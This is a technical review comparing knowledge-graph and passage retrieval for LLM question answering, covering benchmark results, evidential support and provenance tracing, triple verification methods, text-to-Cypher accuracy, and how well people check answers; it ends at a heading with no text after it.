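Fan and colleagues state that repeated search narrows the gap between graphs and passages, but their averages support this only slightly. Search-o1 narrowed the gap by about 6 points and GraphSearch widened it by about 4, so the average across the two fell only from 27.2 points to 26.6. The narrowing was clearer on HotpotQA, where Search-o1 cut the gap from 27.7 points to 9.0. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gap grew with every kind of repeated search, either because graph methods improved more than passage retrieval did or because passage retrieval scored lower.

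A more basic problem with crediting these gaps to the graph is that the systems searched different text. The passage system searched all of Wikipedia as of 2018, while the graph methods used only the text supplied with the questions. That text is far smaller and includes the paragraphs needed for the answers, so the passage system had a much harder task.

RAPTOR's results suggest that this matters a lot. RAPTOR used the same small collection as the graphs, but it stores a tree of summaries, without entities or relations. With GraphSearch, it scored 55.3% on MuSiQue, the highest of any method, compared with 13.3% for passages. RAPTOR's 42-point lead over passages therefore can't come from a knowledge graph.

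Comparing the methods that shared a collection better shows what a graph adds. With GraphSearch, HippoRAG 2 beat RAPTOR by 18.5 points on HotpotQA and 8.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and tied with it on MuSiQue. This is some evidence for graph-guided passage retrieval. But RAPTOR uses summaries, which can lose details, so the result doesn't show how HippoRAG 2 compares with a plain search of the same passages.

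The result also depends on how answers are scored. Fan and colleagues' main measure accepts any response that contains the right answer, however long it is. On F1, which penalizes extra words, the gap on HotpotQA was only 2.5 points with Search-o1. With GraphSearch, passages were half a point ahead, although the long responses brought both scores down to about 6.

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 32-billion-parameter version as the answering model reduced Search-o1's gap on HotpotQA from 9.0 points to 6.2, but increased it on MuSiQue from 19.8 to 23.4.

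### Questions that models can already answer

HotpotQA dates from 2018, so its questions and the Wikipedia articles behind them have had years to enter training data. A model that has memorized an answer will score well with any external memory, which hides differences between graphs and passages.

*How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a model's training date can affect its score. They asked three Qwen models questions about films and sport, written in March 2024, without giving them any documents. A model with training data up to June 2023 answered 24.4% of the film questions correctly, and one with data up to mid-2024 answered 43.9%. On sports facts that change quickly, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 27.4%. Asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the older models answered *Dune* and the newest answered *Dune: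 Part Two*.

The newest model was also better in general, but its rating on a public leaderboard was only about 7% higher, so most of the improvement probably came from what it had read.

To limit this problem, Lin and colleagues built HybridRAG-Bench from research papers published after the models' training data ended. The papers cover reinforcement learning, technology policy and bioinformatics. A program called EvoKG extracted a graph from the papers in each field, and a language model wrote 2,869 questions from paths in the graphs and their source text. Human reviewers judged 92% of the reference answers in a sample correct.

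The table gives the average accuracy over the three fields for two of the seven models. EvoReasoner, which comes from the same earlier work as EvoKG, follows links in the graph and also reads the text.

| Evidence | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 20.8% |
| Triples one link from the question's entities | 32.6% | 23.6% |
| Passages | 44.7% | 45.9% |
| Passages and those triples | 51.9% | 46.7% |
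| HippoRAG 2 | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| EvoReasoner | 73.6% | 66.4% |

The row closest to triples-only retrieval again scores well below passages, and for DeepSeek it scores below having no evidence at all. This is surprising because the questions came from the graphs, so the graphs should contain the facts needed to answer them. Collecting only triples one link away makes multi-hop questions harder to answer. But with Qwen2.5-72B, these triples also did worse than passages on questions that need a single fact, by 9 to 20 points depending on the field. Lin and colleagues inspected the responses to hypothetical questions and found that the triples often led models to reply that they didn't know.

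Triples were more useful when added to passages, and the best results came from methods that use both text and facts selected from a graph. On the hardest multi-hop questions, Qwen2.5-72B averaged about 25% with passages and 53% with EvoReasoner. These questions were taken from a graph, as were Nishida and colleagues' questions about medical abstracts and Wikipedia, and this gives graph methods an advantage. EvoReasoner's lead would probably be smaller on questions that people ask for their own purposes.

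The rankings also depend on the model. HippoRAG 2 scored 16 points higher than passage retrieval with DeepSeek but 12 points lower with GPT-5 Nano.

With newer papers, models can still answer some questions correctly without evidence. Without documents, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered about 20% of the ordinary single-fact questions, but about 64% of those asking what would happen if some detail were different. A model can often give a sensible answer to such a question from general knowledge.

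DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano both date from 2025, and stronger models have come out since. Passages alone added 25 points for GPT-5 Nano but only 4 for DeepSeek, which is much larger, so results from small models may overstate how much a plain passage search helps a strong one. EvoReasoner still added 33 points for DeepSeek, which suggests a strong model can benefit greatly from outside evidence when the search finds the right facts.

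## Does the answer follow from the retrieved evidence?

A model can answer correctly without support from the retrieved evidence, or ignore the evidence and still give an answer that it supports. A model can also follow the evidence faithfully and be wrong. If a triple names Steven Spielberg as the director of *Inception* and the model repeats the name, the evidence supports the answer, and a checker can trace the mistake to that triple.

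### How researchers score support

For passages, the usual measures are citation recall and citation precision. The model writes an answer with citations after each sentence, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the cited passages. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages together fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support a fully supported sentence. A citation helps if its passage supports the sentence alone, or if the sentence's other citations aren't enough without it.

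Suppose an answer reads "Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*. He was born in London." The first sentence cites a passage that names Nolan as the director and another that only discusses Leonardo DiCaprio. The second sentence cites a passage that gives Nolan's year of birth but not the place. One of the two sentences is fully supported, so citation recall is 0.5. Only one of the three citations supports its sentence, so citation precision is 0.33. Neither score depends on whether the answer is true or whether the model read the passages before writing it.

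The same calculation works when a model cites triples. Researchers can also score the path through the graph that links the question to the answer, which doesn't require a judge. Dell'Oro (2026), in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, finds the shortest paths between the entities in a question and its correct answers, then counts a retrieved path as correct if it contains one of them. In one example, the question is who Mario's brother is. A path that links Luigi to Mario through "brother of" passes, but a path through a series of rivals and friends fails.

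This test is stricter than looking for the answer's name, but it does not check which relation each link represents. If a graph contains both Nolan's birthplace and (Christopher Nolan, residence, London), the two paths to London are equally short, so the residence triple would pass as evidence of where Nolan was born.

Other studies describe a test of correctness as a test of support. *KG-Guard* (2026) presents a program that detects hallucinations in answers from knowledge graphs. Its training labels depend on whether an answer matches the dataset's reference answer, so a lucky guess is labelled sound and a well-supported answer missing from the reference list is labelled a hallucination.

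### A readable path that proves nothing

Han and colleagues print the two triples that led a model to the expected answer, the English Electric Canberra, in the question about a British jet bomber:

- (No. 12 Squadron, combat in, South West Pacific theatre of WWII)
- (No. 2 Squadron, equipped with, English Electric Canberra jets)

The triples for this question have no entity in common, so they don't form a chain, although Han and colleagues say the graph methods succeeded here because they captured the chain of reasoning. Each triple is short, readable and relevant to the question, so a hurried checker could easily accept them.

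A program could catch this error by requiring each triple to share an entity with the next, but that would not be enough. Even if both triples were about No. 2 Squadron, they would show only that the squadron fought in the war and flew Canberras at some point. Squadrons change aircraft, and this one must have received its Canberras later, since the plane dates from the 1950s. The triples would need dates as qualifiers to show that the question itself rests on a mistake.

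Microsoft's GraphRAG also gave the expected answer, using a summary stating that the Canberra "saw action as a bomber unit in the South West Pacific theatre". That wording fits a squadron, not an aeroplane, so the model that wrote the summary probably attached a squadron's history to the aircraft it flew. The answer does follow from the summary, but the summary is false. The passage system scored zero for refusing to answer, although its refusal was the best of the three replies.

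Their question about when the Russian Civil War ended shows the opposite problem. The passage system answered 1923, based on text about minor skirmishes continuing into that year. The reply was marked wrong because the expected answer was October 1922, but a checker could see where the date came from and judge whether the skirmishes should count.

### Questions that the documents cannot answer

About 300 of the questions in MultiHop-RAG, the set of questions about news articles, have no answer in those articles. The correct reply is that there is insufficient information. Any other reply lacks support, so these questions test support more directly than ordinary accuracy does. The table shows Han and colleagues' results on them with Llama 3.1 8B, alongside accuracy on answerable questions that ask the model to identify something from several articles.

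| Evidence | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Triples only | 98.7% | 55.8% |
| Triples with their source text | 97.3% | 67.4% |
| Passages | 96.0% | 92.2% |
| RAPTOR | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, local search | 80.1% | 86.9% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, global search | 19.3% | 89.3% |

Triples-only retrieval has the best refusal rate (first column), but its lead over passages is about eight questions, and a system that always refused would score 100%. Triples-only retrieval also answers far fewer of the answerable questions, so some of its refusals are probably due to missing knowledge.

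The results on comparison questions also suggest that the model often declined to answer when it was given only triples. Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should get about half of them right, but the model scored 22.6% with triples alone, compared with 57.6% with passages. To measure caution, researchers would also need to count how often each system refuses questions whose answers are in its documents.

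Global search, by contrast, often tries to answer unanswerable questions. Its summaries cover many topics, and the model seems to treat loosely related material as an answer. Even with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, global search refused only 14.0% of these questions.

Several changes that improve accuracy also make models less likely to refuse. The next table shows the effects of five changes that Han and colleagues tested. Overall accuracy covers all questions, including unanswerable ones.

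| Change | Model | Overall accuracy | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a reranker to passages | 8B | 67.0% → 69.9% | 96.0% → 83.7% |
| Search passages repeatedly | 8B | 67.0% → 69.8% | 96.0% → 71.8% |
| Repeat local search | 8B | 69.0% → 67.8% | 80.1% → 50.5% |
| Build the local-search graph with GPT-4o | 70B | 71.2% → 75.1% | 88.7% → 81.1% |
| Add local search to passages | 70B | 65.8% → 77.6% | 91.4% → 59.5% |

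Combining passages with local search gives the highest overall accuracy of any setup in the MultiHop-RAG tests, but it also leads the model to answer about 40% of the questions that have no answer. Someone who chose a system by accuracy alone would pick this one despite these unsupported answers.

### Evidence that the model fails to use

A model can also answer a question incorrectly when the retrieved material contains the answer. Zarrinkia (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, measured how often this happens with KET-RAG, a system that retrieves a mixture of entity descriptions, relations, summaries and original text. The test used 500 questions from each of three datasets and gave the model about 10,000 tokens of material per question.

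| Dataset | Answer appears in the material | Llama 3.1 8B correct | Share of errors with the answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.8% | 67.0% | 84% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 81.0% | 31.4% | 80% |
| MuSiQue | 77.2% | 23.6% | 73% |

Zarrinkia calls the errors in the last column reasoning failures and concludes that reasoning, not retrieval, is the main bottleneck. But the test, much like Chepurova and colleagues' test of answer coverage, only checks whether the answer's text appears in the retrieved evidence, so a mention in an unrelated sentence counts. Some of these errors must therefore be retrieval failures, in which the evidence contained the answer's text but lacked a fact needed to reach the answer.

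Dell'Oro's path test partly addresses this problem by requiring a complete path from the question to the answer. Even so, 60% to 70% of the errors that GPT-4.1 nano made with an unaltered graph occurred when a correct path was available. That supports Zarrinkia's conclusion, though some of the "errors" may have been correct answers. Dell'Oro reviewed 100 answers that the model had given without evidence and that had been scored as wrong. Of these, 44 were valid but were either missing from the reference list or inconsistent with it.

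Zarrinkia also tried three changes to help models use the material. The first is a prompt that has the model write the question as triples with blanks, in the style of the graph query language SPARQL, and then fill in one blank at a time. For the birthplace question, the triples would be (Inception, director, ?person) and (?person, place of birth, ?place). The second change follows links from the question's entities and keeps only the closest material, about 4,000 tokens. The third chooses between the query-style prompt and a plain-language one based on the question type, and tries the other if the model replies that it doesn't know.

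With all three changes, the 8B model was at least as accurate as an unaided 70B model. Zarrinkia also reports each model's refusal rate, so subtracting the percentages of correct answers and refusals from 100% gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model and method | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: refused | MuSiQue: wrong | 2Wiki: correct | 2Wiki: refused | 2Wiki: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
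| 8B, plain prompt | 23.6% | 52.0% | 24.4% | 31.4% | 46.0% | 22.6% |
| 8B, query-style prompt | 28.8% | 20.6% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 21.6% | 32.8% |
| 8B, all three changes | 35.6% | 6.2% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 7.2% | 28.0% |
| 70B, plain prompt | 35.2% | 16.2% | 48.6% | 48.8% | 34.8% | 16.4% |
| 70B, query-style prompt | 43.8% | 8.0% | 48.2% | 61.0% | 30.6% | 8.4% |

On MuSiQue, the query-style prompt raised the 8B model's correct answers by 5 points and its wrong answers by 26. Most of the plain prompt's "reasoning failures" there were probably refusals, which don't mislead users. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the query-style prompt raised the 70B model's correct answers by 12 points and halved its wrong ones. Writing a question as triples can improve a capable model's use of evidence, but it can also lead a weaker model to complete the pattern with something the evidence doesn't support.

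### Passages and triples on the same questions

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) compared passages and triples on open-ended questions, such as why Nixon resigned. A program split each paragraph-long answer into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

The triples came from DBpedia, a public graph built largely from Wikipedia. The models received separate triples, paths of connected triples, or a subgraph (a connected group of triples chosen for relevance). The passage system read Wikipedia paragraphs and searched repeatedly as it reasoned.

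| Evidence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5% | 65.7% |
| Separate triples | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| Paths | 75.6% | 70.5% |
| Subgraphs | 75.3% | 70.1% |

Connected triples score about 5 to 6 points higher than passages. Passages also score below all three kinds of graph evidence on a second measure, which checks each claim with Google searches. Sui and colleagues attribute the passage system's lower scores to irrelevant or conflicting text.

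These scores measure whether claims are true, not whether the retrieved evidence supports them. A claim that GPT-4o remembered from training gets full credit if Wikipedia confirms it, even if no retrieved triple mentions it. To measure support, the researchers would have had to check each claim against the triples or passages that the model received.

The comparison also favours the graph, because Sui and colleagues made sure that DBpedia could answer every question and prepared a small neighbourhood of about 48 entities for each one. The result also does not carry over directly to a graph like Wikontic's, which contains extraction errors.

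In their tests where GPT-4o was given no evidence, its comprehensiveness rating rose from 65.4% to 71.6% when it reasoned step by step several times and combined the results, but the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 55.3% to 53.2%. An explanation can therefore look more thorough while being slightly less accurate.

### What happens when the graph changes

To test whether a model relies on the evidence it retrieves, researchers can alter that evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), an early example, tested question-answering models after altering every link in their graphs. People also rated whether the altered graphs were still readable and useful. If a model stays accurate when the facts in its graph no longer make sense, those facts can't explain its answers.

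Sui and colleagues made similar alterations, such as deleting links, connecting them to the wrong entities and swapping their relations. Separate triples and paths continued to help until about half of the links were altered, or about 40% when the program replaced relations with plausible but wrong ones. Subgraphs were less affected by the alterations.

They present this as good news because real graphs contain errors, but the result is ambiguous for checking answers. The model may have found enough correct facts among the damaged ones, or it may have relied on its own memory when the triples looked wrong. In the second case, the user gets a better answer along with evidence that contradicts it.

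Dell'Oro's test separates these possibilities by replacing the answers. It uses 1,462 questions from WebQSP, each with a small graph of relevant facts. A program replaces each correct answer wherever it appears in the graph, so the altered graph remains consistent. For names and places, a language model writes "slight", "significant" and "comical" replacements, and a fourth version uses meaningless strings of eight characters. Replacement years differ from the originals by 3, 30 or 100.

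GPT-4.1 nano then answered from paths that two methods had found. In Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a model proposes a sequence of relations and a program looks for matching paths. About 16% of the proposed sequences match nothing in the graph. Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR) lists the real paths near the question's entity and prevents the model from writing any others, so every path it writes exists in the graph. They can still be irrelevant, and only 67% of GCR's paths were correct on the unaltered graphs.

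| Replacement | GCR: gave the graph's answer | GCR: gave the original answer | RoG: gave the graph's answer | RoG: gave the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – | 80% | – |
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Meaningless string | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

In the remaining cases, the answer matched neither version. When the model gave the original answer, it contradicted the graph and most likely relied on its memory. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted these answers as correct. With RoG, the full GPT-4.1 followed the graph no more closely. On a sample of 86 questions, it gave the original answer about 30% of the time when the replacement was plausible or comical, and 57% when it was a meaningless string.

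Memory doesn't explain all the failures, though. When GCR was used with slight replacements and a correct path was available, the model followed the altered graph on 72% of the questions it could answer unaided and 67% of those it couldn't. If memory were the only cause, the second figure should have been much higher than the first. The model may also have treated the altered facts as implausible or misread the paths.

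Dell'Oro also compares these results with ClashEval, an earlier test that altered text documents. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for an altered one in 31% of the ClashEval cases. In Dell'Oro's test, excluding the meaningless strings, the two GPT-4.1 models did so in 46% to 76% of cases when a correct path was available. The higher rates might mean that models follow graph paths more faithfully than text, but they might also reflect the different models and questions, or Dell'Oro's prompts, which explicitly told the models to follow the supplied information.

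Think on Graph, a third method in the same test, instructs the model to answer from memory when it reaches its search limit without enough evidence. Unless the program labels those answers, users can't tell them apart from answers that came from the graph.

### Checking each step against the passages

Triples can also help check answers when the evidence is ordinary text. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads ten passages and writes its reasoning one triple at a time. A second model, the verifier, compares each triple with the passages before the first model can continue. The verifier looks for four kinds of error in a fixed order. The examples below illustrate these errors with the question "Where was the director of *Inception* born?"

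| Error | What the verifier looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | A loop or a break in the chain | After finding Nolan, the model looks up DiCaprio's birthplace |
| Attribution | An entity or relation that the passages don't contain | The model writes that Nolan was born in Paris, which no passage mentions |
| Logical | A wrong relation between entities that the passages do mention | A passage states that Nolan studied in London, and the model writes that he was born there |
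| Final answer | Sound steps that don't reach the answer | The model stops at "Christopher Nolan" |

The squadron triples would fail the first of these checks. When the verifier finds an error, it returns an explanation and a suggested correction, and the first model tries again, up to three times.

Kwon and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the verifier on sound chains of reasoning and copies with deliberate errors. They tested it with five small and medium-sized models on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Average accuracy rose from 76.7% without a verifier to 85.6% with one, with the largest gain on MuSiQue (63.9% to 75.6%). When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell to 75.2%. A model that misinterprets a passage while answering may well repeat the error while checking.

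The verifier also helped newer models, although the tests used only 100 questions per dataset. Average accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 90.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. On MuSiQue, however, GPT-5.4 mini scored two points lower with the verifier.

These figures all measure accuracy. They suggest the verifier catches real errors, but they don't show what share of the steps it accepts are in the passages. The verifier was also trained on the same three datasets, so it may do less well on a company's contracts or medical records.

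Before the tests, Kwon and colleagues removed questions for which a program could not find a chain of triples from the passages to the answer. These made up 3% of HotpotQA's validation questions, 7% of 2WikiMultiHopQA's and 14% of MuSiQue's. Some probably have faulty or incomplete evidence, so even a correct answer would not be supported by it. For others, the program may have missed a fact while turning the text into triples. The filter therefore leaves questions that suit reasoning in triples.

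In another experiment, they removed one of the passages needed for each answer. Three of the models still answered 44.9% of the questions correctly. Unless another passage repeated the missing fact, those answers came from memory or a shortcut. The researchers then trained the verifier to recognize missing evidence and write a search query for it. With the three passages each search returned, accuracy rose to 85.8%.

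## How is an answer traced to its source, and a wrong fact corrected?

Suppose a user asks where the director of *Inception* was born, and a system answers "London". If the system cites two passages, an auditor reads both, finds the sentence that names Christopher Nolan as the director and the one that gives his birthplace, and confirms that they are about the same man. If the system uses a graph, the auditor reads two triples:

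- (Inception, director, Christopher Nolan)
- (Christopher Nolan, place of birth, London)

This takes a few seconds, and the shared entity makes the chain easy to follow. But the auditor then knows only that the answer follows from the graph. To check whether the documents support the triples, they have to open each provenance link, read the same two sentences, and compare each triple with its sentence. A passage audit doesn't require that last step.

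Without provenance links, the auditor can only test the triples for consistency. They can confirm that the triples connect, that the types obey the schema, and that the graph contains only one birthplace for Nolan. If the graph held (Christopher Nolan, place of birth, Chicago) instead, it would pass all these tests. To find the error, the auditor would have to search the documents from scratch.

Chepurova and colleagues call Wikontic's graphs verifiable, but they didn't test whether people or programs could verify its answers.

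### From an answer to the words behind it

*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) presents a program that keeps every link between an answer and its source. When a language model extracts a triple from a document, it also quotes the words it used for the subject, the relation and the object. Ordinary software then searches the document for the exact position of each quotation, and returns any it can't find to the model for correction.

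To answer a question, the model writes a query in SPARQL, and a database runs it. The result is the final answer, so no model rewrites it. The database also returns a formula that shows which triples produced the answer. Multiplication joins triples that the query used together, and addition separates alternative routes to the same answer. For Nolan's birthplace, the formula would be *a* × *b*, where *a* is the director triple and *b* the birthplace triple. If another document also named Nolan as the director, in triple *c*, the formula would become (*a* × *b*) + (*c* × *b*), and an auditor could see that the answer doesn't depend on either document alone.

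The program produced a complete trace, from the answer to the exact words in the source, for 193 of 200 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 118 of 200 from MuSiQue. These rates are probably optimistic because El Amrani and Galárraga built each graph from only the paragraphs needed for the question and gave the model the expected answer in advance.

A complete trace can also lead to text that doesn't support the answer. The table shows three of the cases they inspected.

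| Question | Answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the director of *Meesaya Murukku* from? | India (correct) | The quoted word "Indian" describes the film, not the director |
| When did the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* cease operating? | 1986 (correct) | The query never established who published the game |
| When was Aldobrandino's father born? | None | The graph held the father under two identifiers, so the query couldn't connect him to his birth date |

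An accuracy score would count the first two answers as correct, but the traces exposed their faults. The trace didn't help with Aldobrandino because the query returned nothing, which left no triples to follow, so someone had to inspect the graph itself. El Amrani and Galárraga describe individual cases and don't count how many of the 311 traces have faults like these.

When a language model searches a graph and writes the answer itself, its citations may leave out some of what influenced the answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) found that removing the entities a model had cited made its answers much less accurate, but that entities the model had visited and not cited also affected the answers. An auditor who reads only the citations can therefore confirm that they support the answer, but can't tell how the model reached it.

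### How reliable are the quotations?

A provenance link is useful only if the quoted text is in the document. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, tested this while building a graph from 2,000 papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper as a PDF and wrote triples, quoting a supporting passage for each one. One program converted the PDFs to plain text, and another scored how closely each quotation matched that text, from 0 to 100%.

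They didn't require a perfect match, partly because the prompt told Gemini to replace words such as "this model" with the model's name. The table shows how many quotations fell below each of three thresholds.

| Similarity required | Quotations not found | Not found, excluding tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Most failures came from tables and figures, which Gemini and the conversion program often put into words differently. Gemini may have read many of them correctly, but an auditor can't confirm that with a text search. Quotations from ordinary prose were much more reliable, but a quotation could still pass at 80% with a wrong number or a missing "not".

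A genuine quotation may also fail to support its triple, so Acharya and colleagues had a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the two. They also checked that each triple conformed to the schema and that its quotation was present. Of the original 39,964 triples, 23,327 passed all three checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 98.96% of these correct, but it had also done the filtering, so the human ratings are better evidence. Three annotators judged a sample of 1,000 triples, and the majority accepted 625 of the 631 that had passed every check.

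The support check was also strict. The annotators accepted 79% of the sampled triples that it rejected. In one case, a paper stated that the land component of a climate model had been upgraded to CLM4.0, but the quoted passage didn't name the climate model. Gemini rejected the triple that linked the climate model to CLM4.0, but the annotators accepted it.

The share of correct triples was 98.96% with or without the check that the quotations exist. But without the check, the graph would have contained 845 more triples, all with quotations the program couldn't find. A graph can therefore be accurate and still contain facts that nobody can trace to a source.

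If several papers state the same fact, the graph stores a quotation from each. About 11% of the distinct relations drawn from the papers are stated in at least two of them. But the graph doesn't record which paper first reported the finding and which ones only repeated it, so several quotations may all come from one experiment.

### Checking triples automatically

If a triple has no quotation, a program can look for evidence elsewhere. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARP, which uses a language model to investigate one triple at a time. The model starts with a plan based on the relation's definition and records of similar investigations. It can then look up definitions, nearby triples and paths in the graph, or search Wikipedia or the web. After each result it chooses its next step, and it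 finishes with a verdict and the evidence for it.

For example, to check the triple (Inception, director, Steven Spielberg), SHARP could look up what "director" means, list the film's other triples, and search Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the film and Spielberg.

Ma and colleagues tested SHARP on triples from two public graphs, Freebase and Wikidata. They made half of the triples false by replacing one entity with another of the same type, an error that a schema check can't catch. SHARP classified 87.1% of the Freebase triples and 93.6% of the Wikidata triples correctly. It also did better than a single-pass method that searched the same sources.

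These figures would look different in an ordinary graph, where far fewer than half of the triples are false. The Wikidata results imply that SHARP rejected about 98% of the false triples and 11% of the true ones. At those rates, in a graph of 1,000 triples with 50 false, SHARP would flag about 49 false triples and 104 true ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be mistaken. The flags would still be useful for choosing which triples a person should review, but they would not justify deleting triples automatically.

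Ma and colleagues read the evidence for 100 correct verdicts and found it relevant in 99 cases, sufficient in 85, and supportive of the verdict in 84. SHARP also tests whether a triple is true, not whether a particular document supports it. If a model adds a true fact that isn't in a contract, SHARP may well accept it, even though an auditor of the contract should not.

Cui (2026), in *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, presents GenVer, a program in which one model turns a triple into a sentence and another uses both to score how likely the triple is to be correct. On four sets of Freebase triples, its accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 91.5%. GenVer was the most accurate method on every set, but its lead over the next-best method was between 0.03 and 2.79 points, and Cui doesn't report how much the results vary between runs. Cui made the false triples by random replacement, so some have obvious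 type errors.

Cui warns that the generated sentence is not independent evidence for the triple. GenVer wrote the sentence from the triple, so their agreement does not show that the triple is true. The sentence can also misstate the triple. From a triple about MC Hammer's Grammy nomination, GenVer wrote that he had won the award for Album of the Year. It turned a false triple linking the film *The Grudge* to Buenos Aires into a sentence about an unrelated song, and then gave the triple a score of 0.9998 out of 1.

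The three methods compare a triple with different things, so their accuracy figures aren't interchangeable.

| Method | What it compares the triple with | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues' support check | The quoted passage | The source supports the triple |
| SHARP | Other triples, Wikipedia and the web | The triple is true |
| GenVer | A sentence written from the triple | The triple resembles correct ones in the training data |

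### What an executable query adds

Some questions need a complete list or a calculation. Feng, Papicchio and Rahman (2024), in *CypherBench*, give the example of the average height of point guards who have played for the Toronto Raptors. Ten retrieved passages are unlikely to cover every player, but one database query can find them all in a graph and compute the average. Anyone with the same graph can rerun the query and get the same result. A language model that reads a long list of triples, by contrast, may skip a player or get the arithmetic wrong.

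The list is only as complete as the graph. If extraction missed a tenth of the players, the query would still return a precise average, with no sign that anything was missing. If the graph held two entries for one player, the average could include him twice.

A query can also answer a different question from the one the user asked. CypherBench tests this with more than 10,000 questions about 11 graphs taken from Wikidata. A model reads a question and the graph's schema, then writes a query in Cypher, a widely used graph query language. In 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote queries that ran 96.3% of the time but returned the expected result only 61.6% of the time.

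Some of the failures were harmless, such as an extra column in the results. In more serious cases, models reversed relations, which can turn a question about a company's subsidiaries into one about its owners, or wrote queries that obeyed the schema but didn't match the question. GPT-4o searched for "Natara River" in a graph that lists the river as "Natara", so its query couldn't find it.

Newer models do better, especially when a program corrects their queries. *CypherGuard* (2026) presents one that uses the database to do this. The table shows the paper's results on nearly the same test questions.

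| Model | Correct without CypherGuard | Correct with CypherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.4% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8% | 94.7% |

Even at 94.7% accuracy, about one query in 19 returns the wrong result, and the user may not have any reason to suspect it. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) reports that at least 91% of GPT-5.5's queries ran without errors on each of 11 datasets, but this doesn't show how many were correct. Orzechowski and colleagues found that schema checks miss most of the remaining mistakes, so someone has to compare the query with the question. A person who knows Cypher can do this easily, but it is nearly impossible for most other users.

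### How well do people check answers?

A literature search found no study that measured how quickly and accurately people check the same answers against a graph and against passages. *Graphionale* (2026) and *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compare graphs with text as ways to display a model's reasoning, not retrieved evidence.

The closest evidence on graphs comes from two small studies in *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026). The studies used a graph of foods, chemicals and diseases that a program had extracted from more than 155,000 papers. In the first, five graduate students checked answers with a table of triples. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into the system and warned the students that answers might be wrong.

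Triples are quick to read, but the students tended to read the answer first and then look for triples that matched it, often to confirm an answer they had already accepted. One was satisfied after checking a couple of rows, and another relied on the table because "that's all we have to believe". They had trouble following chains of triples from row to row, and some assumed that the top rows were the most relevant, although the order meant nothing.

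Lee and colleagues then built VArify, which shows the evidence before the answer, draws the triples as a graph and links them to sentences in the papers. Six food-science researchers tried it. One doubted a triple stating that blueberries contain curcumin, followed the link to the paper, and read that scientists had injected the curcumin into the blueberries for an experiment. The triple was well formed and its provenance link worked, so the researcher had to know enough about the subject to suspect the error and then read the text to confirm it.

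The same researcher noticed that a question about heart disease had returned few foods, and traced the problem to the program, which had searched for "pulmonary heart disease" instead. Participants also pointed out that the triples lacked the doses and concentrations they needed to judge whether a food mattered. Lee and colleagues didn't measure accuracy or time, so the study can't show whether VArify makes checking better or faster.

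In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025), 14 people used a tool that turns questions into graph queries. Seven confirmed answers by opening the linked entries, and five by looking at related facts in the graph. Looking at related facts tests only whether the graph is internally consistent.

Studies with ordinary text have measured how well people check answers. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that locates the evidence for an answer on a web page. With the extension, people recognized 86% of correct answers as correct, up from 71% without it, and 70% of incorrect answers as incorrect, up from 60%. They took 71 seconds to check a correct answer instead of 82, but checked incorrect answers no faster.

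In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people checked claims against sentences chosen by a language model. When the model ranked the sentences and people read them one at a time, they succeeded 94% of the time and read 2.5 sentences on average. When it selected a set of sentences instead, they succeeded 74% of the time and read 3.9.

Both studies suggest that people check answers better when a program takes them to the right sentence. A graph can do this with a provenance link, and a passage system can do it by highlighting the sentence. Without a direct comparison, it isn't clear that the triple itself helps the person checking.

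### Correcting one fact

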